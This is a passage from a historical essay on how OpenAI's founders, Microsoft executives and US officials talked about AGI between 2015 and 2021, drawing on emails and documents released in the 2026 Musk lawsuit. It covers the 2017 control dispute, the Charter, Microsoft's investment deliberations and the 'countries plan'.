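The founders needed billions of dollars, so they considered a for-profit company, and in the summer of 2017 they began to negotiate over who would run it. On 28 August Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, sent him a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted, including a non-negotiable "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI if anyone created it. Musk found this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

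That same day, California's charity regulator received the registration form in which OpenAI described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form may have repeated old wording, and the founders had not settled on a new structure. Even so, their statement to the regulator differed from what they were discussing in private.

As the negotiations continued, Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk 51.2 per cent of the shares and the other three founders 11.01 per cent each, according to Field. Musk wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to twelve people. He added that sixteen might be better "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world".

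A week later Brockman and Sutskever had second thoughts about the deal and sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They reminded Musk that he feared Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that they shared this fear, so it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. He had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiations had shown them that "absolute control is extremely important to you".

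They also had doubts about Altman. They could not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, since his stated reasons had changed, and they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They were unsure of his sincerity even though they were two of the people best placed to judge it. But they credited him with holding firm on who would control AGI when they had been ready to drop the question.

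They also admitted that planning for success had seemed so "hubristic" that they had not seriously considered what it would mean, and that they had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years drive their decisions. The admission was awkward because they had been saying for nearly two years that they wanted to build AGI. It suggests that they believed in it but did not always act accordingly.

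Musk called the email "the final straw" and refused to give "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman said he was enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

For anyone who thinks the mission was a cover for greed, the best evidence is in Brockman's private notes. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he asked himself that September, in a passage that Fortune (2026) quoted from a court order. By the time of the trial his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to AP. Yet the notes from the same autumn also show him worrying about honesty. He wrote that he could not claim to be committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a company with a declared public purpose that can still make a profit.)

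Brockman's notes also give good reason to ask why Musk was saving his fortune for Mars instead of putting more of it into AGI, if he really thought AGI would come first and "change everything". In June Musk had hired the researcher Andrej Karpathy away from OpenAI to work at Tesla, and in August he had told his adviser to hold back his usual quarterly donation of $5 million. He had said in 2015 that "action should follow belief". By 2017 his actions were at least as consistent with wanting AGI for his own companies as with wanting someone careful to build it.

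### The Charter of April 2018

Musk left the board in February 2018, after trying to persuade the others to attach OpenAI to Tesla. On 2 April Altman sent him a draft of a charter, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine." OpenAI published the charter the following week, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and giving its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The draft had said "creative work", so the final definition was broader. It also differed from the usual definition by cognitive tasks, since it measured a machine by the jobs it could do. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described OpenAI as "all-in on AGI".

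In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next 2 years". The promise was meant to prevent a race that left developers no time for safety.

Brockman had made much the same argument privately on 31 January, when he wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. This consistency between private and public statements counts in the founders' favour. But the promise required nothing of OpenAI until a rival was near AGI, and OpenAI would then judge whether the rival's values were good enough. The founders had spent two years telling each other that DeepMind, the most likely rival, could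 not be trusted with AGI.

Brockman's January email is equally useful to sceptics. He called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's "biggest tool". Musk had said on a call the previous September that they must "tell the story" and not lose the moral high ground. Brockman also reported that he and Sutskever had been able to persuade reputable people that AGI "can really happen in the next ≤10 years", and that those people were willing to donate and very eager to invest. In its Charter, however, OpenAI said that the timeline "remains uncertain".

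Those two statements are compatible, because something that could happen within ten years may still take much longer. But the founders stressed the nearer date when asking for money. They also wrote in the Charter that they expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, a reason Sutskever had given Musk in 2016. The public still did not learn that openness had been useful for hiring.

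### What the jury did not decide

The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that in 2015 Google had the money, the computers and the talent, and that "there was no counterbalance". He said he had accepted a for-profit arm, but only one with limited profits that would cease to exist once someone had "figured out" AGI. Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". Zilis's summary and the "Honest Thoughts" email support Altman's account, although in his original plan he was content to leave AGI in the hands of five people he chose himself.

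On 18 May the nine jurors rejected Musk's claims after two hours of deliberation, finding that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose.

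Even a ruling on Musk's claims would not have settled whether the founders believed in AGI. The court would have had to decide whether Altman and Brockman's communications with Musk had created a charitable trust, whether they had broken it, and whether they had enriched themselves unjustly. Whether someone keeps a promise to a donor does not show whether they believe in AGI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* noted that witnesses often returned to the two men's management styles and trustworthiness.

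The litigants also chose which documents people would see. Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting on a 2017 call that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes a longer passage from the notes of that call, which changes the meaning. In it, Musk was asking how to turn the non-profit into "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp". OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking, but it also published only extracts and left gaps in Brockman's notes. The founders also settled a good deal by phone and in person. In December 2018 Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware, but said he "would prefer not to put either of those in email".

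This selection of messages probably makes the founders look more sincere about AGI than a random sample would. Musk argued that OpenAI had a noble mission and abandoned it. OpenAI answered that the mission was real and that Musk had threatened it. Evidence that AGI had been a sales pitch from the beginning would have helped neither side, so neither had much reason to look for it in the emails.

### AGI as a business device

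Merchant thinks Altman and Musk probably conceived OpenAI as a hedge against Google's dominance of commercial AI, and that AGI gave them a story that would attract press coverage, researchers and investors. He notes that OpenAI tended to use the term at important moments in its fundraising, and that it first put AGI at the centre of its mission in the Charter, shortly after Musk left and while it needed new backers. He grants that many of those involved "clearly do" believe in the risks, but thinks this doesn't matter because talk of the risks serves as marketing either way.

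His date is slightly too late. An archived page from before the Charter, kept with the papers of an Open Philanthropy grant, shows that OpenAI already described its mission as "to build safe AGI". The page lists 60 full-time staff. In his memo, Sutskever counted 55 people in July 2017 and planned for 80 by January 2018, so the page probably dates from the second half of 2017. In July 2016, OpenAI still wrote "safe AI".

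The correction only partly weakens Merchant's argument. By the second half of 2017 the founders knew they needed billions, so their public wording changed at about the time they went looking for investors. But the goal predated the search for investors. Altman had proposed building "the first general AI" in June 2015, and Musk had written of "safe AGI" in April 2016. The need for money probably affected how prominently they talked about AGI in public more than what they were trying to build. They were open about the connection by March 2019, when Brockman and Sutskever explained in *The OpenAI Mission* that they had created a new company to raise more capital for the attempt to build AGI.

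Merchant's best example of a belief that also worked as marketing comes from 2019, when an interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI would make money. Altman said he had no idea, and that he had made investors "a soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but Merchant accepts that Altman meant it. Altman had taken a similar line in investment terms in August 2018, advising investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. This was an honest warning about the risk, but it was also exciting for a certain kind of investor to read.

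Whether a company's leaders believe what they say about artificial general intelligence matters little in explaining why investors funded the company. But it matters a great deal to an official deciding whether the company's warnings are worth hearing, or to anyone predicting what its leaders will do when safety and profit conflict.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses "deep hype" to describe promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified time. Because these promises have no date, nobody can show that they have failed, and money and attention keep flowing, whereas ordinary hype fades when the product disappoints. He argues that venture capital thrives on such promises and that forecasts of AGI often shift with funding cycles.

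This describes the Charter's uncertain timeline fairly well, but not Sutskever's memo, which gave prices, numbers of processors and deadlines of three and four years. Belsunces Gonçalves worked from the statements and documents of leading figures in AGI, most of which came much later than these emails. At least one founder privately made promises specific enough to fail, and some of them did.

Sociologists of technology also argue that expectations can help to fulfil themselves. People who hear that a technology is coming invest in it and go to work on it, which makes it more likely to arrive. The $1 billion announcement was an attempt to use this effect. Musk wanted to persuade researchers that OpenAI could compete with Google, because without enough researchers who believed this, it could not.

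Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies this idea to power. He accepts that AI companies use grand visions to reassure investors and manage regulators, but thinks this explanation is incomplete. He argues that a chief executive who writes about the future of civilisation also helps to create the role of a person entitled to decide it. Barkett studied two essays that Altman and Dario Amodei published in 2024 and made no claim about OpenAI's early emails, but his argument also fits the quarrel of 2017. The founders assumed that they would control AGI and disagreed bitterly about how to divide that control. Musk, for example, imagined a board that would decide the fate of the world and calculated that he would need a quarter of the votes.

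## Microsoft weighs OpenAI's claims, 2015–2019

Microsoft's executives argued among themselves about OpenAI for years before the company invested $1 billion in it in July 2019. Many of their emails became public, and several of them had to testify in 2026, because Elon Musk named Microsoft as a defendant in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Their private opinion of OpenAI's talk about AGI is worth knowing because Microsoft had its own AI researchers and a great deal of money at stake. The documents are a partial record, since Musk's lawyers chose many of them to support their claim that Microsoft helped OpenAI abandon its charitable mission.

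### A prestigious customer

Microsoft had no advance notice of OpenAI's launch. On 12 December 2015 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his staff, "Did we get called to participate?", according to the technology news site GeekWire, which went through more than 200 of the court documents. He had seen that the donors included Amazon Web Services, the main rival to Azure, Microsoft's business of renting out computing power. Nadella wondered how OpenAI could be truly "open" if it was tied to Amazon's cloud.

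In August 2016 Microsoft's staff prepared a slide deck, "OpenAI on Azure Big Compute", which made the case for winning OpenAI's business from Amazon. They expected the deal to bring Microsoft "thought leadership" in AI and a "halo effect" for Azure's new service, which rented out the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train AI. They also hoped to attract developers and start-ups that did not yet use Azure. They noted that OpenAI was free of commercial pressure, so its research could improve Microsoft's reputation.

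Amazon was giving OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million, under a contract that was up for renewal that September. Microsoft made a competing offer of computing with a list price of $60 million for $10 million over three years. The $50 million discount is probably what Sam Altman meant when he told Musk that he had negotiated "a $50 million compute donation".

The discount cost Microsoft much less than that, because list prices include a profit. OpenAI paid 24 cents an hour for each GPU instead of the list price of $1.15. In an email quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, the Azure executive Brett Tanzer put the projected loss at $15 million over the three years, but he also expected OpenAI to use up the whole allowance in half the time.

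In return, Microsoft's draft terms committed OpenAI to "evangelize" Microsoft's products to other researchers. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the demand. In November 2016 the two organisations announced their partnership in a blog post about plans to "democratize artificial intelligence".

### The request for Dota 2

OpenAI soon wanted far more computing power. In June 2017 Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia processors to train a program to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Musk's lawyers later wrote that Nadella agreed to provide more discounted computing, according to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*. But after the call, Musk told colleagues only that Nadella would discuss the idea with his cloud team and that there was "a good chance they will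 do it".

On 11 August OpenAI's program beat a professional player at a simpler, one-on-one version of the game. Nadella sent his congratulations, and Altman replied within weeks, proposing a joint team to tackle the full game. He predicted "major new breakthroughs in AI" and thought the result would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". The passages that reporters have quoted do not mention AGI. The project would need about $300 million of computing at list prices, and OpenAI could pay for only some of it.

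Jason Zander, who ran Azure, was willing to treat a modest loss as a marketing expense because he thought "the pop from someone like Sam and Elon" would help the business. But Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* quotes his view that the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million in extra revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently another way. After reviewing the figures with his team, he told Nadella that the deal would cost about $150 million more than the existing contract, which "frankly makes it a non-starter".

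Microsoft never lost that $150 million, which was an August 2017 forecast for a deal it turned down. The number was missing from the version of the email that GeekWire saw before the trial, but PC Gamer found it in the thread released in May 2026. It is also consistent with the earlier contract, on which Microsoft had expected to receive $10 million and lose $15 million. This implies that computing with a list price of $60 million cost Microsoft about $25 million to supply. At the same rate, Altman's request would have cost about $125 million, and newer processors may have been more expensive.

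Some of Microsoft's staff also disliked the subject of the research. The publicity department had taken Nadella's earlier guidance to mean that the company did not want "machines beating humans". Zander thought they were being "overly literal", but the guidance shows that Microsoft was wary of one of the most popular ways to demonstrate progress towards AGI.

Altman then offered to share OpenAI's technology and to work with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, in exchange for more support. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to cover the additional $35–50 million in Azure credits. OpenAI took the Dota project to Google.

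### The emails of January 2018

By January 2018 Tanzer had told Altman that he was struggling to find anyone at Microsoft to sponsor a larger deal. Nadella raised the problem with his senior executives. "Overall I can't tell what research they are doing," he wrote, in a message quoted in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026). He had heard that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of "some big AGI breakthroughs". Nadella thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than Microsoft's teams or its other customers. But Microsoft was only renting out hardware at a discount, and what OpenAI learned did not help Microsoft's work.

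Talk of AGI had therefore reached Nadella, the head of one of the world's largest companies, and he took it seriously enough to pass it on. But he had heard it from Musk, who wanted computing power from him. In his memo six months earlier, Ilya Sutskever had told Musk that AGI was at least six years away. Musk was not necessarily contradicting Sutskever, since a breakthrough could come well before AGI itself, but Nadella seems to have heard the more exciting version.

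Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". He was not sure what Microsoft would get for more money, and complained that OpenAI was treating the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". He said OpenAI was working on games such as Dota 2 and on robots that learned by observation, and suspected that Altman wanted to beat human champions because of a rivalry with DeepMind.

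Scott and Shum rejected the claim that a breakthrough was close. They did not write that AGI was impossible, at least in the published passages. Shum's evidence was a year old, and his list of OpenAI's projects left out its work on language. OpenAI published the first of its GPT language models that June, and this research later did much more than the work on games to change Microsoft's mind.

Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, had spoken to OpenAI's Greg Brockman about working together on "extending human intellect with AI" rather than beating humans. The conversation was friendly, but Horvitz sensed little enthusiasm. He suspected that the Dota project came from "a need to show how AI can crush humans", as part of Musk's effort to persuade people to worry about AI.

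Horvitz was probably wrong about the main motive. In June 2017 Sutskever had told Musk privately that he considered self-play, in which programs improve by competing against one another, a key path to AGI. According to PC Gamer, Shivon Zilis told Musk in April 2018 that the Dota program was improving so fast that some staff worried AGI might arrive sooner than they had thought. OpenAI also continued the project after Musk left its board. Its researchers evidently thought they were learning something about AGI, although Musk may also have welcomed the alarming publicity.

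The executives worried more about Amazon than about AGI. Scott imagined OpenAI going "off to Amazon in a huff" and insulting Azure on the way out. He noted that OpenAI was recruiting well and gaining credibility among AI researchers "very fast", but doubted that its goodwill alone was worth the price. Zander's worst case was OpenAI leaving, criticising Microsoft, and then sharing "some big new innovation" with its competitor.

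Zander concluded that Microsoft should walk away only if it was convinced that OpenAI would not produce any unique and valuable technology. By that standard, even a modest chance of something commercially important was a reason to keep talking, whether or not OpenAI could prove it was close to AGI. His colleagues did not think that chance was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the talks about an expanded deal failed.

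### Scott and the donors

In early March 2018 Microsoft learned that OpenAI was planning a commercial arm. On 7 March Scott asked in an email whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". He wrote that, "ideologically", he could not imagine they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

Musk's lawyers used this email as evidence that Microsoft knew OpenAI was betraying its mission. In May 2026, Scott gave the court a narrower explanation, which GeekWire reported from the hearing audio. He said he had only been asking whether OpenAI had the standing to pursue the plans it was pitching, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and Microsoft board member, not Musk.

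That may be true of the donor, but the word "ideologically" suggests that Scott was also thinking about what OpenAI was supposed to stand for. Microsoft was a defendant, so Scott had a reason to make the email sound less damning. The jury did not have to decide what he meant, because OpenAI's side won on the statute of limitations, as The American Lawyer (2026) noted. The email suggests that a Microsoft executive who doubted OpenAI's progress towards AGI could still believe its donors had been sincere about its mission.

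Later in 2018 Scott had dinner in Menlo Park with Altman and Craig Mundie, a retired Microsoft executive. He learned that Hoffman was investing in OpenAI's new for-profit company and joining the non-profit's board. Altman was raising $500 million and planned to leave Y Combinator to run OpenAI full time. The new company would limit its investors' profits, which Scott told the court he found "surprising and interesting". Microsoft then began to examine a possible investment but was far from agreeing to one.

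### Google's lead in language models

On 12 June 2019 Scott emailed Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates to explain why he had changed his mind. In the message, released as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), he admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" when OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing to produce "the most impressive game-playing stunt". He now called this a mistake, because the laboratories had used the computing systems they built for that work to make language models that Microsoft "couldn't easily replicate".

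His main example was BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. Its largest version had 340 million parameters, which are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Google had made the design public, but Microsoft needed about six months to train a copy because its computing systems were not good enough. Google had the model at least six months before Microsoft started, so it had about a year to put BERT into its products and start on larger models while Microsoft was catching up.

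Scott saw that one measure of how well Google's search engine answered questions had just risen by 10 percentage points, and he found Gmail's suggestions for completing sentences "scarily good". Microsoft had strong researchers, but its core deep learning teams were small and the company was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale". As he studied the gap, he became "very, very worried".

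Nadella replied the same day and copied in the chief financial officer, Amy Hood. He called it a "very good email" that explained "why I want us to do this". Fortune (2024) wrote that the exchange would ultimately "kick-start" Microsoft's AI investment, but his reply implies he already wanted the deal.

The published parts of Scott's email do not mention AGI, but most of its four pages are blacked out, so he may have discussed it there. The email became public through the US antitrust case against Google, and Google had an interest in showing that Microsoft had fallen behind because of its own failings. Scott was also arguing for a large investment, which gave him a reason to sound alarmed. But he is credible because he admitted his own error to his boss and gave details that Nadella could easily check, such as the six months spent on BERT.

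That month Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion, in a confidential memo that GeekWire describes. Scott warned that Google had used its private training systems to pull ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. He argued that building a similar programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky" because Microsoft lacked some of the experience and talent it needed. He also wanted a customer whose needs would push Azure to its limits and show Microsoft what to build. Google had such a customer in its own AI researchers.

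In 2018 Scott complained that OpenAI was using Microsoft only for its GPUs. By 2019 he thought this demand was valuable, because Microsoft would learn how to train large models by supplying a leading laboratory. He could change his mind about this without expecting AGI any sooner.

### Gates's doubts and Hood's view of the profit cap

Gates was not persuaded. According to Nadella's deposition, Gates was clear about "wanting us to just do our own", meaning that Microsoft should develop AI itself instead of betting so much on OpenAI. Nadella said that he and Scott eventually drove the decision. They had concluded that OpenAI's work on large language models, which by then included GPT-2, was more promising than other approaches.

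Nadella acknowledged on the witness stand in May 2026 that Gates had identified a real risk. He called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI. Microsoft would have to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams, and it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported.

OpenAI put a fixed cap on investors' returns, with anything above it going to the non-profit, and presented this as protection for its mission. On 14 July 2019 Hood wrote to Nadella, Scott and others that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to make most of its money from Azure anyway if OpenAI succeeded.

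How much the cap mattered to an investor depended on what that investor expected. For someone who believed that AGI would transform the economy, giving up all profits beyond a very high limit could be a real sacrifice. Hood compared OpenAI with ordinary public companies, most of which would never come near the limit, so she saw the cap as largely symbolic.

Later figures mostly support her. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, and a footnote to his memo described increases of 20 per cent a year from 2025. In a 2025 restructuring agreement, OpenAI committed to spending $250 billion on Azure. But the agreement also removed the caps, which suggests that OpenAI had grown enough for them to matter after all.

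Microsoft also gained the power to block major decisions, such as changing OpenAI's structure, a power that was useful whether or not AGI arrived. It had this power because investors voted in proportion to their contributions, and Microsoft had supplied 85 per cent of the total. It did not have a seat on the non-profit's board.

### What the companies announced

Microsoft and OpenAI described the deal very differently in public. In a joint press release, reprinted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2026), they promised that the partnership would "power OpenAI's efforts to create artificial general intelligence". Altman said the creation of AGI would be "the most important technological development in human history". Nadella said he wanted to "democratize AI" while keeping safety at the centre.

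The release understandably did not mention that Microsoft had needed six months to copy BERT. Microsoft was also careful to present AGI as OpenAI's ambition. OpenAI would use Azure to "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence", while Microsoft would help to build the supercomputers. Microsoft could endorse that wording without predicting that AGI would arrive.

### Whether AGI talk persuaded Microsoft

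The evidence suggests that Microsoft tolerated OpenAI's talk of AGI. Nadella raised Musk's claims with his executives in January 2018, but the two who gave their opinions were sceptical, and Microsoft refused the extra computing. Its known reasons for later investing were Google's lead, the promise of language models and the benefit to Azure, all of which would have applied even if OpenAI had never used the term. The record has too many deletions to rule out that AGI also influenced Nadella, who made the final choice and had been more curious about it than Scott.

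Belief in AGI may still have helped OpenAI indirectly. In his 2019 email, Scott wrote that the interesting thing about OpenAI and Google's laboratories was "the scale of their ambition", which was driving the design of everything from chips to data centres. OpenAI's ambition came largely from its belief in AGI, which also helped it recruit researchers whom Microsoft admired and found hard to replace. Microsoft could therefore want what OpenAI had built even if it rejected the forecasts that motivated the work.

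Nadella's later worries about OpenAI were also about business. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had chosen Microsoft to supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft had then grown more powerful than IBM.

AGI eventually had practical consequences for the partnership, because the companies' contract came to include a clause that could cut Microsoft off from future models if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. An executive who thought AGI was remote could accept this as a minor concession to OpenAI's mission. The clause became a much greater risk once Microsoft had built its products around OpenAI's models, and the companies removed it in 2026.

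## AGI before Congress and US intelligence officials, 2016–2021

Like Microsoft, the US government was a possible source of the billions that OpenAI needed. It could also have regulated AGI. OpenAI's founders had been thinking about government funding and regulation since before the organisation existed.

In June 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose a laboratory that would build "the first general AI". In the same email, he discussed a "regulation letter" they had been planning. Altman had already argued on his blog that governments should regulate superhuman machine intelligence. He suggested releasing the letter once the laboratory was running, with a note saying that the work had made him think about "what sort of constraints the world needs for safety". He offered to leave Musk's name off the letter and expected more people to support it once it was out.

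On a cynical reading, Altman wanted to be inside the industry before anyone wrote its rules. He may also have thought, reasonably, that officials would pay more attention to someone who was building the technology. OpenAI launched in December 2015 without a letter on regulation, and when one of its founders first testified to Congress, he asked for something other than regulation.

### The Senate hearing of November 2016

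On 30 November 2016, seven weeks after the White House published its report on AI, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". According to Route Fifty (2016), it was billed as the first congressional hearing on AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired it, compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and the invention of flight. CRA's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) reports that he and other senators worried whether the United States would keep its lead.

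Greg Brockman appeared for OpenAI, and his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, does not contain the term "AGI". He described OpenAI's mission as building "safe, advanced AI technology" and distributing its benefits to everyone. He said that the world was "moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones", but he meant programs with several abilities that could improvise when they ran into trouble, a much lower standard than matching a person at every cognitive task. He also reminded the senators that advanced AI "has seemed just around the corner for decades".

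Brockman wanted more public money for basic research, better pay for academics on federal grants, and contests to measure progress. He cited the self-driving car races run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2004 the best car covered seven miles of a 150-mile desert course. Three years later, six of eleven teams finished a harder course through a mock city. He thought similar contests in robotics and language would help officials tell real progress from hype, and he supported the White House's plan to watch for milestones.

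Brockman also praised openness, saying that the industrial laboratories were publishing everything they discovered and that this had drawn the world's researchers to the United States. He did not mention that Ilya Sutskever had told Musk in January that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI.

Brockman was more guarded about AGI with senators than with his colleagues. At a hearing on whether America should spend more on AI, he asked for money for the whole field and justified it by pointing to new companies, jobs and economic growth rather than AGI. This suggests that talk of AGI was not mainly a way to get money, since the hearing would have been a good place to use it for that.

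The other witnesses were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. According to The Register (2016), Horvitz discussed the hype around general AI, Moore described existing systems as "idiot savants", and Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" came up. The senators had more immediate hopes. Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) reports that Cruz suggested AI could raise labour productivity by 40 per cent, and that Gary Peters, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, brought up the 35,000 people who die on American roads each year.

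### China and the "AGI Manhattan Project"

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Musk sent a newspaper report about it to his colleagues at OpenAI and wrote that China "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He thought this might be another reason to change course.

Brockman agreed completely and replied with a three-stage path. OpenAI would remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, then operate as a for-profit company doing research and hardware from 2018. The third stage was "Government project", with question marks in place of a date. He gave no details, so it isn't clear whether he expected the government to fund OpenAI, take it over or start its own project. But he evidently believed that AGI would become too important for a state to leave to a private company.

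In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Sam Altman had told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep pace. When officials asked how he knew, he answered, "I've heard things." Citing the same article, Kanchwala (2026) writes in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that Altman repeated the claim at several meetings and promised evidence but never provided it. An official who looked into the claim found no sign of such a project. Landymore quotes the official in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*: "It was just being used as a sales pitch."

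Intelligence officials were better placed than Altman to know whether China had a secret AGI programme, and they had every reason to take the possibility seriously. Their failure to find one does not prove that none existed, however, and the official spoke about the search years later. Altman may have based his claim on China's public plan, which was ambitious and expensive. He had proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI" two years earlier, and might easily have seen one in the plan. But a national plan to develop an industry is very different from a crash programme to build AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that the Chinese government still gives priority to long-term development goals, and that the companies racing towards AGI are American.

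According to Kanchwala, Altman also varied his emphasis by audience. He stressed urgency and national rivalry to government officials, and danger and careful international coordination to people who worried about safety. Each audience heard the view that would make it more likely to support OpenAI, though the two are compatible, since a country might want both to be ahead and to have an agreement. The officials also heard a factual claim that Altman could not back up. These statements are stronger evidence of strategic talk than OpenAI's billion-dollar launch pledge, because the founders at least hoped to raise the money.

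It is poor evidence that Altman doubted AGI itself. He may have believed that AGI was coming, wanted OpenAI to build it, and exaggerated what China was doing in order to get the money. The billions eventually came from Microsoft and other investors.

### The "countries plan"

OpenAI's leaders also considered raising money from several governments at once, an idea that became known inside the organisation as the "countries plan". Accounts differ on how serious the plan was, what OpenAI would have sold, and why nothing came of it.

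In the New Yorker's version, Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, presented ways to avoid an arms race over AI, such as an international body in which laboratories would cooperate on safety. Brockman suggested that OpenAI could instead play the world's powers against one another, including China and Russia, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Hedley summed up Brockman's reasoning as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?", though Brockman may not have put it so crudely.

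Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called the plan "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding", and said it "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each has a reason not to. Here, governments might all prefer that nobody fund OpenAI, yet each would fear being the only one that didn't.

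Kevin Roose gave a second account in The Atlantic in September 2026, based on interviews with more than 150 people for a book. 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), a Chinese summary, says the executives first imagined an international coalition to develop AGI together, share the gains and manage the risks. The idea later became a scheme in which states would pay for priority access. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) also names the United States, China and Russia as the countries involved.

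Another Chinese summary, 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, explains the reasoning that Roose's sources attributed to Brockman and Sutskever. They thought AGI would matter so much to national security that governments would eventually take it away from private companies. If OpenAI was going to lose AGI anyway, it might as well sell the rights early and use the money to build it. The argument fits Brockman's email of July 2017, in which a government project was the last stage. Its obvious weakness was that a company's contract with a rival government would hardly stop a government strong enough to seize AGI from that company.

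Dario Amodei, who had joined OpenAI in 2016, objected in a December 2017 email to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives. He warned that the plan would probably intensify an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities, and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. He wanted OpenAI to aim to benefit humanity, which was hard to reconcile with selling priority access.

OpenAI disputes these accounts. It called the New Yorker's description "ridiculous" and said that, at most, "ideas were batted around at a high level" about encouraging nations to cooperate, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. It later told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

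Some of the plan's critics have reasons to make OpenAI look bad. Amodei and Clark are now at its main competitor, Anthropic, and Hedley has campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring as a business. But Amodei wrote his email at the time, years before Anthropic existed, and The New Yorker says it reviewed other documents from the period. Amodei would hardly have written to the executives about atrocities if they had been discussing only general cooperation. OpenAI's denial may be accurate in a narrow sense, since the plan concerned rights to a future technology rather than the technology itself.

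The accounts also differ on how the plan ended. According to The New Yorker, OpenAI dropped it some months later, after employees talked of quitting. Hedley said losing staff "was always something that had more weight in Sam's calculations" than the risk of a war between great powers. According to Roose, OpenAI shelved the plan when Microsoft invested. Microsoft did not invest until July 2019, so the threat of resignations more likely ended the plan, and Microsoft's money later removed the need for it.

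The episode shows that talk of AGI could be both sincere and alarming. Brockman and Sutskever's reasoning makes little sense unless they expected AGI to be powerful enough for states to fight over, and Amodei objected because he expected this too.

### The House hearing of June 2018

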